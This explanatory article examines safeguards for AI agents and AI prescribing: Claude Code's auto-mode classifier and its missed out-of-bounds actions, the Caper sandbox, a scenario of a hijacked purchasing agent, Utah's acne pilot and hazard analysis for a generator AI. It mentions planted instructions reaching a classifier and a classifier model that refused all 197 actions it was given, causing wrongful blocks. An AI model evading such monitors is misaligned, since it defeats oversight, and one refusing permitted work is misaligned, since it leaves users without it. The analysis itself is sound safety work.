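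Stating the limits also improved functionality. When Claude Code reran all 128 tasks with an extra sentence stating the limits, it attempted nothing outside them, and the share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. These are best-case results because the limits came from the answer key, whereas real users forget some limits and get others wrong.

Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier reduced misses on the 24 actions from 10 to 1. This improvement was misleading because the model refused to judge any of the 197 actions that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

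Yang and colleagues also measured how much a classifier misses when it can't see what the agent has read. They ran nine models through the same checking procedure, with the limits stated. The models missed 60% of out-of-bounds job cancellations without the output of earlier commands, because a job number doesn't show who owns the job, and 4% with it. But that output could carry planted instructions to the classifier, a risk the researchers did not test, so Anthropic can't simply include it.

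### Running a command before approving it

A command's text may not show what it will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that cleans up and rebuilds a program with a standard command. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it removes only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another. A classifier that is given only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

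The Caper system saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which network connections it attempted. A model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly destroys a file, each paired with a harmless task that uses the same command. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless tasks. The six systems included auto mode, but the researchers ran it with another company's model as the classifier, so its result doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells.

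This design improves both function and safety, but it requires a snapshot and a recorded trial run for each command. A snapshot can restore files but can't undo an email or a payment, so Caper keeps the network off while it tests a command. That limits the design's usefulness, because much of what companies want from agents happens outside the workspace.

### The default goes further than the advice

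Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. It also said the mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still recommended that people review such changes themselves, and it states in its current documentation that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

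Auto mode is now the default even for people who review actions carefully. They see a notice the first time a session starts in auto mode, and people who had already chosen another mode can keep it. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law still start with manual approval. Everyone else has to know the advice and switch modes before doing risky work.

Anthropic has reasons for the change. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. At business customers that adopted auto mode, the people who use it complete about 25% more proposed code changes, though people keen to use it may be more productive anyway. If most people approve prompts without reading them, a default that relies on careful reading also protects only a minority of users.

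Anthropic's own examples of successful customers suggest that the default alone isn't enough for serious work. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and one of them reviews anything that goes to another team. An engineer at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Gusto restricts its agents' access before the classifier checks anything.

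Some of these protections are easy to get wrong. If a user types "don't push", meaning that Claude should not publish its changes, the classifier blocks attempts to push. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the instruction may be lost. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen.

### What six cyber agencies recommend

In May 2026, six government cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and giving each agent no more access than its task requires (least privilege).

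The guidance illustrates the danger with an agent that handles purchasing. "To reduce friction", a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, when the agent starts work. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments, and the records look normal because the trusted agent carries out these actions.

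Approval fatigue and this kind of broad access both arise because people find a safeguard tiresome and weaken it to get more done. But a classifier would only partly protect the purchasing agent, because the agent's job is to approve payments and a fraudulent payment may look like any other. Least privilege would reduce the damage even if every check failed. If the agent could prepare payments but not release them, the attacker could not release them either.

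The agencies and Anthropic disagree most clearly about who decides when to involve a person. The guidance says the system's designers or operators should decide, not the AI. It calls for human approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as before an agent deletes critical records or sends data out of the network. In auto mode, a model makes that decision for most of the actions that matter. The guidance also says agents should stop and consult a person when they are uncertain, whereas auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Yang and colleagues' results support the agencies' position here, because asking whose files to delete would have supplied the missing limits.

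The tester study, however, is a serious problem for the agencies' approach. Testers caught only 14% of clearly dangerous commands, and only 17% even early in a session, which makes human approval a poor final safeguard. It probably works only if prompts are rare and concern something a person can judge, such as whether to delete the customer table from the live database. The guidance is compatible with this, since it calls for approval of high-impact actions, not every command.

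Despite the dispute, the agencies and Anthropic agree on several points. The agencies recommend isolation, lists of forbidden actions, and a second agent that checks tasks against policy before they run, as auto mode roughly does. They accept approval by several agents for moderate stakes, but want a person to approve as well when stakes are high. Anthropic likewise says that checks by a model aren't enough on their own because they will always miss something.

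A company can bring auto mode much closer to the guidance by writing rules that always block certain commands and others that always ask a person. Its operators then decide which actions need approval, and the classifier handles the rest. Such rules match a command as written, so the same action inside a script may get past them. For the most damaging actions, it is safer not to give the agent the necessary password or key.

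## Approving an AI to prescribe acne treatment in Utah

Anthropic could decide for itself when Claude Code may act without asking, but a company needs a government's agreement before its AI can prescribe drugs, because the law normally lets only licensed people prescribe.

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York start-up, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The service starts at $4.99 a month, and physicians review its work in three stages (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Nolla's AI makes the initial prescribing decision, whereas the AI in an earlier Utah pilot, from the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions that a doctor has written.

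According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), an adult verifies their identity, gives consent, answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. After 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) reports that the app calculates an "acne severity score" from the pictures and can choose only from treatments that people approved beforehand.

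### A waiver that denies being an endorsement

Utah's AI policy office, the state division that licenses professionals, and the company Nolla made the deal. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months and requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its proposal. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The agreement also states that Utah does not endorse or approve the technology, and it forbids Nolla to imply otherwise in advertising.

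The agreement is still an official approval in practice, since Nolla could not have started without it. But the state has only allowed the system to run, without vouching for it.

### The choices that are in writing

According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can prescribe low-risk treatments that go on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, but not oral drugs, hormones or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that causes birth defects. The app must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, organ impairment or any other reason to avoid the drugs.

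Each exclusion trades some function for safety, and a doctor who disagrees can point to the specific rule. The age limit alone excludes most teenagers, the most typical acne patients. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes to lower the limit to 13 if the data are good, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

Even the definition of severe acne is a published threshold, a score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment. Doctors usually score this scale in whole numbers, from 0 for clear skin to 4 for severe acne. The rule is fixed, but its inputs are less reliable. If the app estimates severity from photographs and scores a severe case at 3.4, the rule does not exclude the patient. The pregnancy rule likewise depends on the patient knowing that she is pregnant and saying so.

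Review then loosens in steps. The state and the company describe them as follows:

| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a person | None given |

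To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no exclusions missed by the AI, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. It is also unclear whether the 500 patients include the first 100. If the earlier stages last only their minimum times, Nolla could reach the third stage at the end of December 2026 and spend nine months of the pilot there.

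### What 100 and 500 patients can show

If there are no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the rule of three puts the true error rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. If there are none among 500, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% would still mean 60 serious errors in 10,000 patients.

Rare harms can easily get past these gates. If the AI seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such case among the first 500 would be about 60%. This matters less for the drugs' side effects, since doctors have prescribed these drugs for decades. It matters more for mistakes that a doctor might not make, such as treating another skin disease as acne, because no earlier record of them exists.

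The 3% and 0.6% limits also assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only a share *d* of the serious errors, finding none in *n* patients means the true rate is below about 3/(*n* × *d*). With a single reviewer who catches half of them, the limit for 500 patients rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. Two reviewers who each independently catch half would together catch three-quarters, so the limit for the first 100 patients would be 4% rather than 3%.

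The two physicians' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both see the same photographs and answers. If a patient wrongly reports that she isn't pregnant, a third or fourth reviewer would not help. Physicians reviewing real patients probably pay more attention than the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, but nobody has published how many errors Nolla's reviewers would catch. The company could measure that by secretly adding some unsuitable prescriptions to the queue.

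Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, but the first stage can end after four weeks. The state could therefore let the AI prescribe on its own before anyone knows whether its first patients got better.

A sample of 100 patients is too small for the 95% agreement target to reliably distinguish an AI just below it from one just above it. If the target applies to one prescription for each of the first 100 patients, an AI with a true agreement rate of 93% would pass 29% of the time by chance. One with a true rate of 96%, about what Nolla reports from earlier cases, would fail 21% of the time. The state says the evidence for leaving the first stage covers "hundreds of cases", which would make the test more reliable, but 100 patients can supply that many only if repeat decisions about the same people count.

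Measuring agreement also gives a disagreement over which of two creams is preferable the same weight as a prescription the patient should never have received. Doctors disagree with each other too. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers in early data on Doctronic agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. A physician who approves a prescription has also already seen the AI's choice, which makes agreement more likely. Asking the physician to prescribe first and compare afterwards would be a harder test, but it would take more of the physician's time.

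In the third stage, most errors that cause no obvious reaction will go undetected. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and made one such error per 1,000, it would make about six in half a year. A 10% sample would have about a 47% chance of including at least one of them.

### What would stop the pilot

The state requires Nolla to report any severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure within 24 hours, and the app then goes back to full physician review. A single event triggers this change, so the decision doesn't depend on how often such events occur.

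The published rules are vaguer about lesser errors. A company that misses a benchmark cannot move up a stage, but the Utah Office of AI Policy has not published a rate of wrong prescriptions at which a third-stage pilot would have to move back down. The office can end a company's agreement at any time and for any reason. If the agreement rate in the monthly samples fell from 96% to 90%, the office would have to decide then whether that was acceptable, with patients already using the service and the company arguing for more time.

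The company is also the first to judge much of the evidence. For example, it has to recognise a severe event before it can report one. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Fadul, the company's medical adviser, is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. The state says it verifies the key figures and has outside auditors and academic organisations examine the AI's decisions.

Nolla may also have a financial incentive to refer fewer patients to a physician, even though the state says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by doing so. Nolla charges $4.99 a month and offers physician consultations at no extra charge, so a few minutes of a physician's time could easily cost more than the patient pays.

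Utah has already had to correct one of these gates. Doctronic's AI was going to send renewals straight to pharmacists once physicians had reviewed 250 prescriptions in total. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, so physicians would have reviewed an average of 1.3 prescriptions per drug and might never have seen some drugs. The state now requires 250 reviews within each group of medications before renewals in that group can skip physician review. If physicians find no serious errors in those 250, that supports an upper limit of about 1.2% on the serious error rate for the group, whereas the old rule supported that limit only for the overall mix of drugs. The state also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

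### Who signs for the remaining risk

In US federal agencies, by contrast, a senior official must grant a computer system an authorisation to operate before the agency uses it. Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, the official receives three main documents: a plan of the system's security and privacy controls, an assessor's report on how well they work, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for repairing them. The official then decides whether the remaining risk to the agency, to individuals and to the country is acceptable. Staff can prepare the decision, but only the official can sign it.

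The list of weaknesses is the most useful part for exposing a tradeoff. An official who needs a system soon can accept an unrepaired flaw, but the file records who accepted it and until when. However, a busy official may sign without reviewing the file carefully. The framework also concentrates on security and privacy, so a system could pass it and still recommend the wrong treatment.

Nobody in Utah signs a comparable statement. The state signs a waiver but says it is not approving the technology. A licensed physician's name goes on every prescription, Nolla must carry insurance or self-insure for harm that its AI causes, and the patient consents. Patients can still sue, but it is less certain whom a court would hold responsible. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out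 whether a company like Doctronic is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor normally is.

### When the supplier changes the model

All this evidence concerns the model used to treat the first patients. If Nolla replaces the model that scores acne with a newer one, the system's behaviour can change in unexpected places, so 500 patients without a serious error under the old model are weak evidence about the new one.

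Under the Utah agreement, changing the proposal requires a written amendment signed by all the parties. This strict rule protects patients only if the proposal identifies the model specifically enough that replacing it counts as a change. If the proposal promised only "an AI system that analyses facial images", the company could replace the model without an amendment.

After an official signs an authorisation to operate, the agency keeps monitoring the system. The people who run it assess how changes affect the risk, and a significant change can require the official to make a new decision. If a model runs on a supplier's servers, the agency may not know about a change unless its contract requires the supplier to give notice.

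The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve updates to a device before the manufacturer develops them. In 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to accept a predetermined change control plan as part of a device's application. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should contain a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that fits the description and passes the tests, without a new application.

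For an acne app, such a plan might allow retraining on more photographs of dark skin. The protocol could require testing every new version on 3,000 stored cases that were not used to develop it. To pass, the version would have to miss no exclusions and be no less accurate in any group of patients. By the rule of three, passing would put the rate of missed exclusions below about 0.1%, as long as the stored cases resembled real patients. Treating 13-year-olds would change whom the device is for and probably require a new application.

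This is the best of the three arrangements for a product that changes often, because it sets the passing standard before the company has a finished update it wants to sell. Its weaknesses are that the manufacturer runs the tests itself and that a plan can't cover a change nobody foresaw. It works better for a developer that controls its own model than for one that rents a model from a supplier who may change it without warning.

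It is unclear whether the FDA's rules apply to Nolla. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needed FDA review before the pilot began. The state says its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority. In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in Utah's refill programme.

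### Cheap, fast treatment and the doctors' objections

The argument for the pilot is that it is hard to see a doctor. Nolla says that about one in three Americans live where health care is scarce. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told KSL that Utah has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. Fadul argues that dermatologists should spend their time on melanoma, not routine acne. A 15-minute scan is also much faster than waiting for an appointment.

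The evidence that the AI prescribes well comes mostly from the company, Nolla. It reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases, and that it tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. These figures are encouraging about ordinary patients, but agreement doesn't show that anyone's skin improved. A 4% disagreement rate would also mean 400 disagreements in 10,000 cases, and how serious they were would matter more than how many there were.

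The gain in access may also be smaller than it sounds, because Americans have been able to buy adapalene, a drug related to tretinoin, without a prescription since 2016. Its over-the-counter sale also suggests that choosing the wrong mild cream usually does little harm. That makes acne a sensible place to start, but success there would be poor evidence of how well AI would treat urinary infections and influenza, which Fadul would like it to take on next.

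Utah's experience with Doctronic is a reason to wait before judging either benefit or harm. After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits, because the pilot was to measure most benefits in later phases. An outside team that attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

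Physicians have objected most strongly to that earlier pilot. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact. The board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state did not suspend the pilot, but the board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals, including Nolla's.

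Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, described the Doctronic pilot as "giving something that is not human a medical license". Sunil reports that Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who train and take examinations for years. That is a fair objection to using 100 patients as the entry test, but it is weaker against a program that can choose from only a few creams, since a doctor's licence covers nearly all of medicine.

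On 24 November the AI office published a draft law that would set general rules on some of these questions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Only the first stage of Nolla's pilot meets that definition. In the second stage a physician reviews prescriptions after they have gone out, and in the third no physician reviews the prescriptions for most patients.

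## Judging a proposal to add AI to an industrial generator

Utah and Nolla agreed on numerical limits before the AI treated anyone. An owner who wants to add AI to a power station or factory also has to choose such limits, and a sample assessment from nine government agencies shows how easy it is to leave out the most important ones.

In December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical plant such as dams, waterworks and generators. The guidance includes a fictional company's assessment of an AI that would predict generator failures 30 days ahead.

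### What the sample assessment leaves out

The fictional company wants 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% higher overall equipment effectiveness, a measure of how much of its potential output a machine delivers. Data collection may use at most 80% of the network's capacity. The company must protect the data and log access to it. False alarms must be "rare" and come with enough context for staff to act on them.

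The only risk listed in the assessment is that a false alarm might lead the company to replace equipment too early. The assessment leaves out missed failures, where the generator breaks down without warning, although the system's purpose is to prevent them. It gives a figure for network capacity but none for false alarms, and it requires "reliable" detection without stating what share of failures the AI has to catch. It also doesn't compare the AI with any other technology, although CISA advises owners to check first whether an established one would meet their needs.

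Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA tells owners to find out how many misses and false alarms to expect, and how the false alarms compare with the real ones. But a supplier could meet all the numerical targets in the sample assessment with a poor detector. The sample is only an illustration, and a real assessment would presumably be longer, but companies tend to copy samples.

### Putting numbers on misses and false alarms

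The expected-cost formula makes the problem visible. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the AI makes one forecast per generator per month, and 20 of every 1,000 forecasts concern a generator that is about to fail. An unexpected failure costs $400,000 to repair, because it damages other parts, and stops the generator for ten days. With a warning, the repair costs $100,000 and takes two days. A false alarm leads to an inspection that costs $15,000 and takes half a day. The company can choose between three thresholds:

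| Per 1,000 forecasts | No AI | Sensitive | Middle | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures missed, out of 20 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| False alarms | 0 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Cost of repairs and inspections | $8.0 million | $4.1 million | $4.7 million | $5.7 million |
| Reduction in cost | | 49% | 41% | 29% |
| Days of downtime | 200 | 106 | 114 | 138.5 |
| Reduction in downtime | | 47% | 43% | 31% |

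All three thresholds meet the targets for downtime and maintenance costs, even the quiet one, which misses 12 of the 20 failures. If the company counted only false alarms, the risk named in the sample, it would choose the quiet threshold, because five false alarms cost $75,000 and a hundred cost $1.5 million. Counting missed failures as well reverses the order, because each miss costs $300,000 more than a planned repair. The expected cost of errors per forecast is then $2,100 at the sensitive threshold, $2,700 at the middle one and $3,675 at the quiet one.

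The requirement that false alarms be "rare" also favours fewer warnings. At the sensitive threshold, 100 of the 118 alarms are false, and a maintenance crew could reasonably complain. Moving to the middle threshold removes 80 false alarms but adds 6 misses, or about 13 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. A miss costs as much as 20 false alarms here, so the sensitive threshold is better. If an inspection cost $30,000, a miss would cost only as much as 10 false alarms, and the middle threshold would be better. The company therefore needs to know what an inspection costs before deciding what "rare" should mean. A testable requirement would be to miss at most 10% of failures and raise at most six false alarms for each real one.

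Whether the crew keeps checking alarms matters as much as the price of an inspection. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. If the crew ignored a quarter of all alarms at the sensitive threshold, the expected cost would rise from $2,100 to about $3,100 per forecast, which is more than the middle threshold would cost with a crew that checks every alarm.

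Savings can also disappear if the company cancels its regular inspections because it now has the AI. Suppose those inspections had been preventing another 20 failures. Without them, 40 of every 1,000 forecasts would be for generators about to fail. If its miss rate stayed the same, the quiet threshold would miss 24 of them, which is more than the 20 unexpected failures the company had before it bought the AI.

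The company would struggle to check the miss rate from its own records. With ten generators, it would need more than eight years to collect 1,000 forecasts. Even then, 2 misses in 20 failures would be compatible with a true miss rate from about 1% to 32%. So the company would have to rely on the supplier's results from other plants, whose machines may be older, newer or more heavily loaded.

### The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, step by step

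The formula compares settings of a finished design. Engineers also need a way to find tradeoffs while they can still change the design cheaply. Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000), in *ATAM*, describe such a method, the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, which they developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It has nine steps:

1. The evaluators explain the method to the stakeholders, such as customers, users, managers, testers and the people who will maintain the system.
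2. The project manager presents the business goals.
3. The architect presents the design.
4. The architect identifies the main approaches in the design, without analysing them yet.
5. The group turns general aims such as "security" into scenarios, each with an event and a response that somebody can observe, and ranks them.
6. The evaluators examine how the design would handle the most important scenarios.
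7. All the stakeholders suggest more scenarios and vote on them.
8. The evaluators test the design against the scenarios with the most votes.
9. The evaluators present the results.

During the analysis, the evaluators look for sensitivity points and tradeoff points. A sensitivity point is a part of the design that strongly affects some measurable quality. A tradeoff point affects two or more qualities differently. In an example from Kazman and colleagues, the speed of a communication channel is a tradeoff point if a faster channel lets the system handle more work but is less reliable.

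The evaluators also record risks, which are important decisions that nobody has made yet or whose consequences nobody fully understands. By this definition, the missing number for false alarms is a risk. Evaluators use the method to find the decisions that need closer study. It doesn't predict how fast or secure the system will be, because an early design has too little detail.

### One-way data or lasting access

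One such decision in the generator project is how the AI gets its data. The plant could send readings out one way, so that nobody outside can open a connection into it. Or it could give the AI lasting access, so that the AI can fetch data whenever it needs more. Four scenarios bring out the difference:

| Scenario | Data goes out one way | The AI has lasting access |
|---|---|---|
| Function: a bearing starts to wear | The AI gets the usual hourly readings and cannot ask for more | The AI can fetch detailed vibration data at once |
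| Security: an attacker takes over the supplier's server | The attacker can read the data and falsify forecasts, but has no path into the plant through this link | The attacker also has a possible path into the plant |
| Safety: the data stops arriving overnight | The AI cannot ask the plant what is wrong | The AI can check |
| Future change: the company wants the AI to reduce the load on a worn generator | Engineers must build a new connection, which somebody will probably review | The existing connection may be enough, so the change may escape review |

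The direction of the connection is a tradeoff point, because lasting access improves the diagnosis but weakens security. How often the plant sends data is a sensitivity point for the freshness of the forecast, but freshness hardly matters here because a one-hour delay is 1/720 of a 30-day warning. The sample assessment includes a requirement to process large amounts of data "in near-real time", which this forecast doesn't seem to need.

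One-way transfer is therefore the better choice for this project, and CISA recommends it too. The main loss is detail, but the company can recover much of it by having the AI include a request for a longer recording in its report. A technician would then approve and send the recording. This might take a day, which is soon enough for a 30-day forecast.

One-way transfer still leaves some exposure. CISA notes that a central store of operating data can help an attacker plan a more precise attack. The plant could send summaries, which reveal less and use less bandwidth, but a summary may omit the pattern that precedes a rare kind of failure. People also act on the forecasts, so an attacker who falsifies one could still get a healthy generator shut down.

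### Qualities that a conventional review may miss

The scenarios depend on which qualities the group thinks of. Pons and Ozkaya (2019), in *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems*, argue that five qualities need particular attention in systems with AI: security, privacy, data centricity, sustainability and explainability. Their paper is a position paper with examples from healthcare, so it gives reasons for the list but does not test it. Most of these qualities also apply to a generator.

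Data centricity means designing the software around the data and the ways it can change. If a technician replaces a temperature sensor with one that reads two degrees lower, the forecasts may change even though the code hasn't. Sustainability concerns the different speeds at which the data, the trained model and the model in use change. If the company retrains the AI after an overhaul of the generators, it has to test the AI again before relying on it, which is slow because few generators fail.

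Explainability matters because a maintenance planner needs a reason to open a machine that seems to be running well. A technician can check "vibration at this bearing has doubled in three weeks" but not "failure risk 71%". Privacy is probably less important here than in a hospital, though operating data can reveal trade secrets, and shift logs can identify individual workers.

Pons and Ozkaya also say that engineers should specify each quality on a measurable scale, which the word "rare" does not provide. Safety is not one of their five qualities, although they discuss it for medical devices. In the architecture method, too, safety gets attention only if someone proposes a scenario about it and others rank that scenario highly. To search for dangers systematically, a company also needs a hazard analysis.

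### System-Theoretic Process Analysis and its four unsafe actions

Older hazard analysis methods mainly identify parts that can fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an incident on Washington state's car ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off, to stop thieves from towing them. The ferries' movement triggered the device, and nobody could drive the cars off in port.

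STPA has four steps. In the first, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. For the generator, the losses might be an injury, a wrecked machine and a power cut. The hazards might be that the generator runs with a dangerous fault (H-1) and that the plant cannot supply the power its customers need (H-2).

They then draw the system as a set of control loops showing who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. The AI recommends a repair, the planner orders it, the crew carries it out, and the sensors report on the generator. An arrow from the AI to the planner doesn't mean the planner will follow its recommendation.

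In the third step the analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types, which apply to the AI's recommendation like this:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the generator | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The AI does not recommend a repair while a bearing is failing | H-1 |
| Giving the command | The AI recommends shutting down a healthy generator while the backup is already out of service | H-2 |
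| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI recommends a repair five days before a failure, but the spare part takes three weeks to arrive | H-1, H-2 |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | The AI withdraws a warning after one normal day, before anyone has inspected the bearing | H-1 |

Early replacement, the only risk in the sample assessment, belongs in the second row. The table shows that it can be much worse than the sample suggests, because a needless repair costs a little money if a backup is available but can cause a power cut without one. The analysts must therefore state the circumstances that make each command unsafe. They can then turn each entry into a requirement, for example that the AI's recommendation must show whether the backup is available.

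In the last step, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. The AI might give no warning of a failing bearing because its training data contained few such failures, because a new sensor reads too low, or because the data has stopped arriving and it is still using yesterday's readings. The analysts also look for safe commands that nobody carries out, such as a correct warning that the planner dismisses after a month of false ones.

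The stale readings connect the two methods because a choice made for security creates a new safety problem. One-way transfer improves security but prevents the AI from checking whether the plant is still sending data. A simple remedy is for the plant to send a timestamped message every hour. If none arrives, the AI can display "no forecast" instead of "no fault found".

STPA assumes the worst case. An analyst can't cross out an unsafe action just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard might fail. This keeps people from dismissing dangers too early, but it produces long lists and doesn't weigh the entries against each other. The expected-cost formula can help compare some of them, because the company can estimate how often a detector misses failures. The formula is much less useful for a design flaw like the stale readings, which occur every time the data stops and have no natural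 error rate.

### Evidence that the methods find problems

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, and took much less time and money. They developed and teach the method, so independent tests are more informative.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students analyse a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used a different method on each system. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst starts from each part and works out what happens if it fails.

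| Method | Share of all the safety requirements reported | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements, but it took about a third longer than fault tree analysis, which contradicts the claim that it is cheaper. It still produced about 10% more requirements per minute than failure modes and effects analysis. The students were beginners, and experienced analysts might be faster with any of the methods. The first column adds up to 100%, so it shows each method's share of the combined output and not how many dangers all three missed.

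Making STPA more consistent takes more time. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that a more formal version of the last step is more rigorous and repeatable and often finds flaws nobody knew about. However, its extra rules take longer to teach.

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to advanced AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses it to derive the requirement that safeguards always match the abilities and independence of the AI model in use. The same requirement would help the generator's owner, because a review of an advice-only version no longer applies if the supplier's next version can also adjust the load.

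*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The researchers found hazards such as an unlogged call to the model, a report issued with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. These problems are plausible and specific, which is good evidence that the method can be applied to systems with AI. Neither example measures whether the analysis prevents accidents.

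Evidence on the architecture method is thinner. In *Risk Themes Discovered through Architecture Evaluations*, Bass, Nord and colleagues (2007) found, across 18 evaluations, twice as many risks from what designers had left out as from what they had done. The generator assessment fits that pattern. The study also found no relationship between a system's goals and the kinds of risk it had, although 18 evaluations is a small sample for detecting one. If the result is right, a company can't simply reuse the list of risks from another project with similar goals.

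### Cost, the people in the room and the unforeseen

An evaluation with the architecture method typically takes three to four person-weeks. Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026), in *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, put the cost at $5,000 to $10,000. With the invented generator figures, even a $10,000 evaluation is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 30 chance of preventing one missed failure. A small company adding AI to a cheap pump might reasonably skip the evaluation.

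AI can make the first draft of an evaluation much cheaper. Kakran and colleagues gave language-model agents the roles of customer, manager, architect and evaluation team, and had them redo 18 published evaluations with the method. Each run took less than five minutes and cost less than $0.50. Two of the researchers scored the completeness of the results between 3.2 and 3.6 out of 5, depending on the model. In one case the agents raised a sensible concern that the human evaluators had missed.

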